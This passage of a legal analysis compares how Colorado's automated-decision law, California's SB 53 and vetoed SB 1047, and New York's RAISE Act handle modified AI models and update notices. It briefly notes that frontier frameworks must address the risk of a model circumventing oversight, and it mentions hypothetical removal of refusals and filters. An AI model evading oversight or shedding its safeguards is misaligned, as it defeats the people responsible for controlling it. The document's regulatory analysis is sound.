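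The law excludes routine maintenance, cosmetic changes and bug fixes, but only if they do not materially influence the outputs, performance or stated use. The exclusion adds little, because such changes would not have met the test anyway. It makes clear, though, that a vendor cannot avoid the duty by calling a release a bug fix if it changes who gets an interview.

A vendor that rewrites a covered ADMT for a new stated use has probably made both a material update and a modification. But only a covered ADMT can have a material update, whereas a modification can turn an uncovered tool into a covered one. An update can also count before its effect occurs, if that effect is likely, while a modification counts only once it results in a changed use.

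| | 2024 modification | 2026 modification | 2026 material update |
|---|---|---|---|
| System changed | Any AI system | Any ADMT | A covered ADMT |
| Effect that counts | A new foreseeable risk of discrimination | A material change in use | A likely material effect on outputs, performance or stated use |
| Exemption | Some planned learning | None | Maintenance, cosmetic changes and bug fixes without a material effect |
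| Main consequences | New impact assessment, updated public statement, developer status | Notice to deployers; developer status if the ADMT becomes covered | Notice to deployers, with records of it |

A developer must notify each deployer of both kinds of change "within a reasonable time". The law sets no number of days, does not require notice before release, and specifies little of what a notice must contain. Public release notes are enough if the developer also tells each deployer directly that it has published them. An employer that needs two weeks' warning before the ranker changes will have to put that in its contract.

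Developers must also give notice of changes to a covered ADMT's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. The statute does not limit this duty to material changes. This duty is the closest the 2026 law comes to requiring a warning about bias. If the vendor removes a step that checks scores for differences between men and women, it has changed the ranker's risk mitigation and must notify employers, even if it expects little effect. If it learns that the ranker works badly for people with foreign degrees and adds this to the known limitations, it should probably notify employers too, although the software has not changed.

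These notices are due only where someone marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the system to influence consequential decisions. A vendor therefore has at least a good argument that it owes no notice to a customer that uses a general-purpose product to influence such decisions without the vendor's involvement.

### What disappeared

The 2026 law drops the developer's public statement and the impact assessment, including the reassessment after a modification. It also drops the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. The law firm Davis Polk counted impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the 2024 act's most controversial elements.

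The replacement law also drops the exemption for planned learning, which depended on an initial impact assessment that is no longer required. The exemption is hardly necessary now, because a system that adjusts itself to new data normally keeps the same use. For example, a hiring screener that learns to mark down applicants with employment gaps is still used to screen applicants.

It is less clear whether learned changes are material updates. The reference to model parameters suggests that they could be, since learning adjusts parameters. But "patch", "release", "revision" and "new version" all describe something a developer issues, and "update" may have the same sense here. If weekly learning counts, the vendor might try to satisfy the duty with a single notice explaining how the screener learns. The statute neither approves nor rules out this approach, and the definitions in the August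 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) do not cover material updates or modifications.

A vendor that adds commuting distance to the screener must notify the employer, but the law doesn't specify what the employer must do with the notice. The employer has to keep records and give rejected applicants accurate information on request. It doesn't have to compare scores from before and after the update or ask the vendor whether anyone else has.

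Developers must supply instructions for monitoring a system. The August draft calls for methods such as collecting and analyzing aggregate data, which could well reveal that an updated screener rejects more applicants from one part of a city. But the statute does not require deployers to follow the instructions.

The 2026 law has no equivalent of the 2024 act's exemption for small deployers, so a company with 40 employees has the same duties to keep records and inform applicants as one with 4,000.

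### A bank that adapts a scoring tool

Suppose a Colorado bank licenses a general scoring tool that predicts which customers are likely to close their accounts. The vendor sells it for marketing, which the law does not treat as a consequential decision. The bank retrains the tool on ten years of its own loan records to predict who will default, and loan officers start relying on the score when they decide applications.

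The bank made the change deliberately, and moving the tool from marketing to lending is a material change of use. The tool becomes a covered ADMT once its score is more than a trivial factor in loan decisions and affects their outcome. The bank therefore meets the test for becoming a developer through modification.

An exclusion probably applies, however. A business is not a developer if it develops and uses an ADMT for internal purposes and does not make it available to another person for use in a consequential decision. The neighboring exclusion for research expressly requires that the research involve no consequential decision, while the internal-use exclusion forbids only giving the system to others for such decisions. The drafters therefore seem to have accepted that a company might make consequential decisions with a tool it does not share. The main objection is that deciding customers'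 loans may not be an internal purpose, particularly because the statute's examples are activities by affiliates and commercial support functions.

Whether the bank is also a developer has little practical effect while it is the tool's only user. A developer owes documents and notices to deployers, so the bank would owe them only to itself. It is a deployer either way, so it must tell applicants that it uses a covered ADMT. If it refuses a loan, it must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for information that includes the tool's version number, request corrections to inaccurate personal data, and seek human review.

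The bank may not need a separate letter. Federal credit law already requires lenders to send certain notices when they refuse credit, and the Colorado law accepts a federal notice for the same decision if it also contains what Colorado requires. The bank can add a short statement to the federal notice saying that a covered ADMT influenced the decision and explaining how to get more information.

Because the vendor sold the tool for marketing, it probably owes the bank no documentation or update notices for lending. If an update changes how the tool handles missing data, the bank might not find out until its loan scores shift. A bank that adapts a general product would get worse information than one that buys a product made for lending, even though the adapted product probably needs more checking. The bank would be wise to negotiate for update notices before it starts using the tool for lending.

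For at least three years after each loan decision, a bank must keep the records needed to show that it complied with the law. These may include version identifiers, changelogs (dated lists of changes to the software) and documentation of material changes to risk mitigation. A developer's three years start when each record is created. A developer that writes a changelog entry in March 2027 may therefore delete it in March 2030. A bank that used the same version for a loan decision in February 2030 must keep its own records until February 2033, so it has reason to save a copy of the changelog before the developer can delete it.

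If the bank licenses its adapted tool to two credit unions for their loan decisions, the internal-use exclusion no longer applies and the bank is a developer. It must give the credit unions a general statement of intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as it knows them, known limitations, instructions for use and monitoring, and any information they need for their own disclosures to applicants. Its records must include version identifiers, changelogs and update notices.

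If the bank had instead built its product around a scoring tool that was already a covered ADMT, it might also become a "midstream developer" under the August draft. Byte Back explained that such a business would have to make reasonable efforts to get the original developer's documents and pass them on to the credit unions. This would give the credit unions some of the missing information, but only if the original developer had documents to provide.

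A year later the bank adds applicants' home ZIP codes to the tool. The tool is still used for lending, so this is not a modification, but it is almost certainly a material update. The bank must notify the credit unions within a reasonable time and record the change. Under the 2024 act, adding such a proxy for race would have required all three institutions to reassess the tool, unless an exemption applied. The 2026 law does not require any of them to check whether the tool now refuses more Black or Hispanic applicants than before.

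### Less paperwork, and less reason to look

At a Senate hearing on May 5, 2026, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association, two groups that often disagree about regulation, testified in favor of the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports, and the Data & Society Research Institute asked for amendments. In October, the privacy group EPIC and its allies urged the state to write stronger rules, while Crenshaw, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected that parts of the draft rules went beyond the statute.

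One argument for the new trigger is that it reduces companies' compliance work. A vendor that ships an update every month can send twelve short notices a year without much difficulty, but each of its customers might have struggled to produce several impact assessments. The new trigger is also easier to apply. A company can usually check its contracts, manuals and settings to see whether a system's use has changed, whereas finding a new risk of discrimination may take thousands of test applications. And a company no longer creates extra paperwork for itself when careful testing finds a problem.

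The 2026 law's clarity is limited to notices and records. The 2024 act presumed that companies had used reasonable care if they followed its requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum argued that court cases may become less predictable without the controls that act prescribed, and that startups may accept this uncertainty more readily than large, cautious companies. Under the 2026 law, the bank can know fairly well what to put in its changelog, but it has less guidance on how much testing would count as responsible.

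The loss of the reassessment requirement is a serious weakness. The 2024 act prescribed no statistical test and let deployers finish reassessing after the change, but it would at least have required them to consider the risk of discrimination again and write down their conclusions. If a lending tool had just started using postcodes, its deployer could hardly have done that honestly without looking at the tool's results.

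Discrimination law still applies to the bank, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a reason to test for bias. That reason is weaker if nobody is likely to notice the bias. A refused borrower would struggle to notice it from one decision, because bias usually shows up only across hundreds or thousands. The new records could help an investigator match a rise in refusals to the update that caused it, but someone would first have to suspect the update had done harm.

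## California's SB 53: a trigger the statute leaves undefined

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but it doesn't define that phrase. Colorado's legislature, by contrast, defined a modification and then replaced that definition with another. SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain publicly how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified, but it gives smaller developers no instructions for deciding.

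### What a developer must publish

Section 22757.12(c) of the Business and Professions Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Colorado's 2024 act would have given companies 90 days after a modification. California allows no time after release, so a developer must decide whether a change is substantial before releasing it.

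| Who | What the report must contain |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | The developer's website; a way for a person to contact the developer; the model's release date; the languages it supports; the types of output it produces; its intended uses; any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use |
| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments carried out under the developer's framework, the results, how far third-party evaluators took part, and other steps taken to follow the framework for that model |

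Neither row includes a requirement to describe what has changed since the last version. If a smaller developer trains its model to be much better at breaking into computer networks, the languages, types of output and probably the intended uses stay the same, so the new report could be identical to the old one except for the release date.

A large developer's summaries are more likely to reflect the change, but only if the developer has assessed the new version. The statute requires the developer to summarize the assessments its framework calls for, but doesn't separately require a new assessment after a modification. An earlier draft came closer to requiring one. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have had to explain when a model had changed enough for them to "conduct additional assessments"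 as well as publish a report. The final text mentions only the disclosures. A developer could arguably summarize its old assessments and explain why it still relies on them, although its framework must also describe how it reviews assessments before deciding to deploy.

A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

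Section 22757.12(c) also does not require developers to keep the report up to date. Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers to keep their public statements accurate, but a California developer must publish a report only at deployment. If a lab relaxes its usage rules in June without changing the model, the restrictions listed in its March report will be out of date, and the lab does not have to correct them.

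### Twelve definitions, but not this one

SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "affiliate", "model weight" and "property", but not "substantially modified" or "new". The lack of a definition for "new" hardly matters, because a new model and a substantially modified one require the same report. The lack of one for "substantially modified" matters more, because developers have only the ordinary meaning of the words to distinguish a substantial change from a lesser one. The National Law Review's compliance guide of July 2026 advises companies to report on substantially modified models but offers no test for what counts as substantial.

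"Substantially" could refer to the amount of work behind a change, its effect on what the model can do, or its effect on risk. These often differ. A lab might spend months of reinforcement learning on making its model a better novelist, with little effect on catastrophic risk. The same lab might need only an afternoon to switch off a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens, which could raise that risk more.

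The act's purpose supports using risk to decide whether a modification is substantial. The act is about catastrophes, and a closing provision requires courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". But risk can't be the only test. The report required of every frontier developer covers languages and types of output and includes no risk assessment, so the legislature presumably wanted the public to know when a model starts producing video.

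It is also uncertain whether switching off the filter modifies the model at all. The wording of the reporting duty suggests a broad reading, under which it does. The drafters wrote "model weights" where they meant weights, as in the definition of a critical safety incident, which includes some unauthorized modifications of weights, but the reporting duty refers more generally to a modified version of a model. The definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk support a narrower reading, because both distinguish a frontier model from "other software" combined with it, and a filter that runs separately looks like other software. The broad reading seems to me to fit the act's purpose better, since the narrow one would let a lab drop its main protection against weapons questions without reporting anything, but a developer could defend the narrow one in good faith.

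Another California law does define substantial modification. The 2024 statute requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, and to do so again for each substantial modification. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* defines the term as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes" the system's "functionality or performance", including the results of retraining or fine-tuning. The drafters of SB 53 knew about this law, because the official summary at the top of the bill describes it.

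The case against applying that definition to SB 53 is stronger than the case for it. A court might apply it because both laws require AI developers to publish information about their products and the terms are nearly identical. But the older definition applies only to its own part of the Civil Code, and it covers systems and services. It would also make many routine updates reportable, because labs release new versions largely to change performance. The legislature would have had little reason to make each large developer explain its own test if it had wanted this one.

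### The criterion that large developers write themselves

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. The sixth includes how the developer determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

The statute requires a developer to describe how it identifies substantial modifications, but it sets no minimum standard for the method, and no state agency approves it. A developer could choose an amount of extra training, a rise in scores on dangerous-capability tests, or a change of version number as its trigger. It could perhaps also write that its safety team considers each case, which would give the public almost no information.

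Once a large developer publishes its criterion, though, it is bound by it, because breaking its own framework carries a civil penalty. This gives developers a reason to be vague. A lab that promises a report after any "meaningful" change can decide almost freely when to report, whereas outsiders can check a promise to report whenever a test score rises by five points.

It is less clear whether the developer's criterion settles the legal question. A lab's framework might count only a new major version number as a substantial modification. The lab could then train version 5 for a year, double its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and still call it version 5. If the statute lets the developer define the term, the lab owes no report. But if "substantially modified" has a meaning independent of the framework, the lab has violated section 22757.12(c) despite following its framework.

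The second reading is probably right. The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, including those without a framework, so the phrase must have a meaning that doesn't depend on one. The duty also doesn't refer to the framework's criterion. The lab would reply that the legislature told it to determine when a report is due, that it published its answer, and that nobody objected. A court might well give this argument some weight, especially if the criterion was reasonable and the lab had applied it consistently.

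The statute also doesn't specify which version a modified model should be compared with. If a developer has made eleven monthly updates since its last report, "an existing frontier model" could mean last month's version or the one in that report. The developer can settle this in its framework by naming the last reported version as the baseline, but the statute doesn't require this.

A developer can also change its criterion. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. So a developer could loosen its criterion on May 1, ship an update on May 10 that would have counted as a substantial modification under the old criterion, and wait until May 31 to publish and justify the change.

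There is a decent case for letting each developer define the test, but doing so means the trigger is not standardized. Any number that legislators picked in 2025 might have been outdated by 2027, and a lab knows much better than a legislature which changes affect its model's dangerous abilities. Because developers publish their tests, outsiders can also compare them. But the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its own findings, and under this approach two labs could make the same update and only one might have to report it.

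### Smaller developers have the duty without the criterion

A frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue must publish a transparency report for a substantially modified version of a model, but it does not need a framework. It therefore never has to state how it decides which modifications are substantial, and can decide case by case without disclosing its reasons.

The gap seems to be a by-product of late amendments. In the July 8, 2025 version, every developer that had used more than 10^26 operations had to explain the criterion, whatever its revenue. The Assembly committee then proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. By September, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the threshold had risen to $500 million, and only developers above it needed a framework, while the rest had to provide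 a less detailed report. Because the criterion was part of the framework, developers below the threshold no longer had to explain it.

Cost may be a good reason to spare a startup from writing a whole framework, but not to drop this item, which a company could cover in a paragraph. But the omission does little harm while a smaller developer's report contains so little. When such a developer wrongly decides that an update is minor, the public loses only a list of languages and intended uses, because the report wouldn't have included a risk assessment anyway.

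Few companies were in this position when the law took effect. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count is nearly a year old, and more developers have probably qualified since. Whether a developer is large depends on its revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of its affiliates, so its status can change overnight. A developer that earned $300 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026 becomes large on January 1, 2027, and the statute gives it no grace period for writing a framework.

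### Silent updates and versions that stay inside the lab

The duty to report depends on deployment as well as modification. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, and the definition doesn't mention an announcement, a new name or a new price.

A silent update can therefore require a report. If a lab replaces the model behind its chatbot and keeps the old name, its users are third parties who can now use the new version. If the change is substantial, the lab has to publish its report by the time it makes the switch. The lab might object that it deployed the model a year ago and has merely kept it available, but the words "substantially modified version" would have little effect if one deployment covered everything the lab later put under the same name.

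The statute is harder to apply to partial releases, such as when a lab shows a candidate version to one percent of users to see whether they prefer it. The statute excludes making a model available to a third party for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, and the lab's purpose here is arguably evaluation. But the users are trying to get their work done and may not know they are testing anything. The exclusion fits outside safety testers and contractors much more naturally. If it covered ordinary customers whenever the lab was collecting feedback, a lab could delay its report by labelling a release a preview.

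A lab probably doesn't have to publish a new report when it widens access to an unchanged model. It might first offer a model to fifty vetted companies, publish its report, and open the model to everyone six months later. The wider release could raise the risk of misuse far more than another round of training would, but the lab has already deployed the model and hasn't modified it.

Internal use is outside the definition because no third party gets access. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the transparency report as due when a developer makes a new or modified version available to a third party. A lab could train a much more capable version in March, have it write code and run experiments for the lab's own researchers all summer, and owe no transparency report until the lab releases it in September. It is unclear whether a parent company counts as a third party, because the statute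 uses "affiliate" only in its revenue test and doesn't specify whether an affiliate is a third party.

Large developers have other duties for internal models. Their frameworks must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Smaller developers don't have to send these summaries, which are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The July draft would have made developers publish the assessments, but the September amendments removed that requirement. So in the example, the state might learn something about the March version by June, while the public would wait until September.

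### Modifications in the computing count

SB 53 also mentions modifications in its definition of a frontier model, where they help decide whether the law covers a model. Operations used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" by the developer all count toward the threshold of 10^26. The Future of Privacy Forum reads this as a cumulative total, and it is hard to read it any other way.

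A model can cross the threshold in an update that nobody would call important. Take a developer that finishes a model in January and improves it three times during the year:

| Month | Work | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original training run | 7.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| March | Reinforcement learning on programming | 1.5 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| June | Reinforcement learning on science problems | 1.0 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
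| September | Fine-tuning for long conversations | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |

The January, March and June versions are not frontier models, so the developer does not have to produce a report for them, even if the March training greatly changed what the model could do. The September update is the smallest of the three and probably the least dangerous, but it brings total training compute above 10^26 operations, which makes the model a frontier model.

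The September version then needs a report whether or not the fine-tuning was substantial. There was no frontier model to modify until September, so this version must be a new one. The developer could argue that a lightly edited old model isn't "new" either, but then a model could enter the law's scope without ever requiring a first report, which the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted. After September, the developer has to decide whether each further update is substantial.

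A developer's plans also matter, because the term "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. If the company had planned all four rounds in January, it was arguably a frontier developer from the start. Duties that depend on that status, such as whistleblower protections, would then have applied months before any report was due.

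The count seems to include only the operations that went into each model. If the developer had instead made two specialized versions of the June model, using 0.4 × 10^25 operations for each, each version would have a count of 9.9 × 10^25 and neither would be a frontier model, even though the company would have used the same total as before, 1.03 × 10^26 operations.

The phrase "other material modifications" does not define "substantially modified". The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are material modifications, so if the same standard governed the reporting duty, every fine-tuned version would need a report, however slight the change. A small round of fine-tuning might use 10^20 operations, a millionth of the threshold. Including it in a running total does no harm, but a report about it would be pointless. Courts also tend to assume that different words in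 a statute have different meanings. Changes to filters and system prompts, by contrast, add nothing to the total because they take no training, however much they change the risk.

The California Department of Technology is reviewing the computing threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, it must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It took public comments until June 1, 2026. The statute doesn't include "substantially modified" in this review, and only the legislature can change the definitions, so the review can't directly clarify the trigger.

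### When somebody else modifies the model

Many companies customize models they did not build. Shortly before SB 53 passed, Neil Chilson pointed out in *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, that the bill required a report for a substantially modified version of a model without specifying who had to have modified it. If an unrelated company altered the model, the original developer might have to update its report. The developer might not know about the change, and it might be unable to get the facts from an uncooperative company, or from an anonymous one if the model's weights were public. Chilson proposed adding one sentence to the bill saying that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duties for the original developer.

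The legislature didn't add it, but the final wording still resolves most of his objection because the duty depends on who deploys the modified version. A frontier developer must publish a report before or while "deploying", and the natural reading is that the same company does both. If someone else downloads a model's weights, removes its refusals and posts the result online, that person has made the modified version available. The original developer has deployed only the version it released, which it has already reported on.

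The objection still has some force when the original developer hosts the modified version. Labs let customers fine-tune models through an online service. The customer supplies the examples, the training runs on the lab's computers, and the lab serves the result to the customer and perhaps to the customer's own users. The lab is therefore making a modified version available to third parties. If the change is substantial, the text seems to require a report from the lab, even though the customer chose the data and may regard it as confidential. A lab with thousands of such customers would want its framework to address this, and Chilson's sentence would have helped only if the customer, not the lab, counted as making the modification.

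The enacted law requires the report from every frontier developer, although Chilson described it as a duty of large developers. Any remaining uncertainty therefore affects smaller developers too.

Chilson also concluded that companies have no duties under SB 53 when they fine-tune someone else's model. This seems correct for ordinary businesses. A reader objected in the comments that the count includes computing for the original training run, so a company that uses 10^22 operations to adapt a model that took 3 × 10^26 has produced a frontier model and should be responsible for it. The adapted model is a frontier model, but whether the company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and this company has used only 10^22 operations.

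SB 53's reporting duty covers a modified version of "an existing frontier model", whoever built it. A company that is already a frontier developer because of its own models therefore apparently owes a report if it substantially modifies another lab's open model and releases the result. A bank that does the same thing owes no report if it isn't already a frontier developer.

### The numbers in the vetoed bill

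California's legislature had tried to assign responsibility for modified models a year earlier with *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have gone well beyond transparency by requiring developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm.

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. Below that level, as Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer remained responsible.

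This would have answered Chilson's question, though not in the way he wanted. A company that spent $15 million and used 4 × 10^25 operations to adapt a model would have been responsible for the result. If a hobbyist spent a few hundred dollars training away the model's refusals, the lab that released the model would have remained responsible. The bill therefore required the original developer's safety protocol to cover the risks of later modifications by others, whereas SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report on the hobbyist's version.

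Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for "derivatives", or altered copies of its model. These included models fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out models that hobbyists fine-tuned cheaply, which were surely among the cases the drafters had in mind. It looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have corrected it.

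SB 1047 was also more explicit about what a modification is. It defined a "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing safeguards against misuse, and building it into other software. Had SB 53 kept this definition, a lab that switched off its pathogen filter would have known that it was modifying the model, and would only have had to decide whether the change was substantial. A lab can now argue that the legislature dropped the wording on purpose, but it is just as possible that the wording was lost with the rest of the vetoed bill.

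The fine-tuning threshold would have been a weak substitute for SB 53's trigger in any case, because it was used to determine who was responsible for a model, not which updates should be reported. None of the three updates in the table above would have met it. The largest used 1.5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, although the three together used 3.3 × 10^25, just over it.

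## New York's RAISE Act: where it follows California and where it departs

The RAISE Act had no trigger for modified models when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. Legislators added one nine months later, when they replaced most of the text with language based on California's SB 53. They copied the phrase "substantially modified version" and, like California, left it undefined.

### How the June 2025 bill handled changes

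The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version passed that June, required large developers to adopt and publish a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol was a written plan for reducing the risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The act applied only to large developers, defined as those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* noted that only California's law required a transparency report before deployment.

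The bill dealt with later changes mainly by requiring developers to review their protocols every year. The review had to account for changes in the models' capabilities, and the developer had to revise the protocol if necessary and publish any material revision. A developer that finished its review in January and doubled its model's hacking ability in February could have left the protocol unchanged for eleven months. But an annual review has one advantage over a trigger based on single updates, which is that it counts small changes together. The final act also requires a yearly review of the developer's framework, but it doesn't mention changes in capabilities.

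The public might have learned little about the modified model even from a diligent review, because the protocol described the developer's procedures. Developers had to keep test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, but they did not have to publish the results.

The bill also required the protocol to describe how the developer would test whether someone could modify a model, or combine it with other software, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A lab planning to publish its model's weights would therefore have needed a procedure for testing what happened when outsiders trained the model to stop refusing requests. The final act has no such specific requirement.

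The bill's strongest protection applied regardless of the size of a change. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. A lab could have broken this rule by switching off a filter that blocked questions about weapons, even without changing the model's weights, or by using a dangerous new version in its own business. Under the final act, internal use does not count as deployment.

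The bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. The smaller model counted as a frontier model if the computing for this cost more than $5 million. The amendments removed this rule, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A lab that now spends $8 million distilling its best model probably doesn't have to report on the result if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations. Even if the small model counts as a modified version of the large one, it apparently has to be a frontier model itself to require a report, because the act defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available.

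### Signed on condition of a rewrite

Governor Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026. In her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes a statement describing the goal as a "unified benchmark" with California.

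Legislators introduced the replacement text on January 6, 2026, as Assembly Bill 9449, with Senate Bill 8828 as its counterpart. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 that month and the Assembly passed it on March 11, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Hochul signed it on March 27.

The rewrite specified what developers' documents must contain, as Governor Hochul wanted. It was less specific about when a changed model needs a new document. The final act includes a test for this, which the June bill lacked, but developers must interpret it for themselves.

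### The final wording beside California's

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. California's law uses the same wording to define when a report is due. The two laws also require the same report contents and count computing power the same way, so a model that crosses the computing threshold through later training does so in both states at once.

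The differences are in the framework clause and in the provisions around the trigger:

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Event that requires a report | Deploying a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one | Same wording |
| What a large developer's framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including how it decides when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures" | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects |
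| Geographical reach | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Instruction to courts | Construe the act liberally to serve its purposes | None |
| Power to fill gaps by regulation | No general power | A state office may adopt rules to implement the act |
| Official suggestions for changing the law | Yearly review of who and what the act covers, but not of "substantially modified" | Yearly report from 2028 that may recommend changes to any part of the act |
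| Universities | No exemption | New York universities exempt for academic research on AI models |

New York's frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. But the words "in detail" and "handles" in New York's law could matter for modifications. Suppose a lab's framework states only that its safety team considers each update and decides whether to publish a report. The lab could argue in California that this sentence describes its approach, but it would have more trouble arguing in New York that the sentence describes in detail how it makes the decision.

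The stricter wording still doesn't specify a threshold. A lab could describe in great detail a method that almost never results in a report, such as a long series of committee meetings that ends in a very high threshold. Under New York's wording, it is easier to object to a vague criterion than to a lenient one.

New York's rulemaking power may be the larger difference. The office could define "substantially modified" by regulation, or perhaps specify which earlier version a developer must compare an update with. California's agency has no comparable general power. New York's courts have less reason to read the phrase broadly, because the act lacks California's instruction to construe the law liberally. They could still support a broad reading with the legislature's findings, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

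### A model that reaches New York

The June 2025 bill already contained the geographical limit, which applies to models rather than companies. A lab with no office in New York is covered if it offers its model to people there. A lab that sells only abroad may also be covered if some of its engineers work on the model in Manhattan, because developing it "in part" in the state is enough. The act doesn't define "operating", but the word would naturally cover a model running in a New York data center.

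The limit could affect a staged release. Suppose a lab develops and runs a substantially modified version entirely outside New York, and releases it to Californians on March 1 and to New Yorkers on June 1. The lab could argue that New York's duty starts in June because the version had no earlier connection to the state. New York's attorney general could reply that the version belongs to a model already deployed there. Either way, California requires the lab to publish its report by March 1, and New Yorkers can read it on the lab's website.

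The argument matters more for a version that never reaches California. SB 53 does not expressly limit its geographic reach. Morrison Foerster thinks it may therefore apply outside the state, while Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that state laws do not. If a Texas lab offered a modified version only in New York, it would clearly owe a report under the RAISE Act, but it is unclear whether it would owe one under SB 53.

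### When a stranger has modified the model

Under Hochul's approval memo, if a frontier developer files an incident report about a model that an "unaffiliated third party" has modified, the report "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" of the incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reproduces the passage. The amended act omits this sentence, so it is evidence of how the governor understood the agreement, not a rule that developers can rely on directly.

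Suppose a lab publishes a model's weights, and an unknown group removes the model's refusals and uses it in a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage. The lab learns about the attack from the news. It doesn't know how the group changed the model and may not know which version the group started from. The memo would let the lab acknowledge these gaps in its report.

This concession is modest because the lab may still have to file an incident report. The act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The text doesn't settle whether a model is still one of "its" models after someone else has altered it. The memo refers to an incident report, "if any", which also leaves this open.

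The developer probably could have filed an honest report without the concession. The act requires a short, plain description of the incident and lets the developer amend the report as it learns more. A large frontier developer can also argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. The memo is most useful as reassurance that officials shouldn't treat an incomplete report on someone else's model as a sign of carelessness.

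New York's negotiators evidently considered modifications made by others, but chose to address only incidents and not transparency reports. Chilson had objected that SB 53 might require a lab to publish transparency reports on modifications it did not make. The negotiators probably saw no need for an exception, since in New York, as in California, the duty to report falls on the developer that deploys the modified version. One could also infer that they meant to leave the original developer responsible for these reports, but that seems less likely.

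New York's law also has the same problem as California's when a customer fine-tunes a model on the lab's own service, because the lab may be responsible for the report. The memo offers little help, even by analogy, because the lab has the customer's training data and the finished model on its own computers and can hardly claim ignorance. A New York rule on hosted fine-tuning would be useful.

Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the act covers them. Most can check quickly, because coverage in New York, as in California, depends on the computing power a company has itself used or intends to use.

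### One update in two states

A hypothetical lab with $2 billion in yearly revenue offers the same chatbot in California and New York. In February 2027 it trains the underlying model to write software more reliably and plans to release the new version under the old name.

The lab starts with the criterion in its frontier AI framework. It can use one framework for both states if the criterion is detailed enough for New York. If the framework requires a report whenever a model's score on a cyberattack test rises by five points, the lab has to run the test before release, because the report is due by the time customers get the new version.

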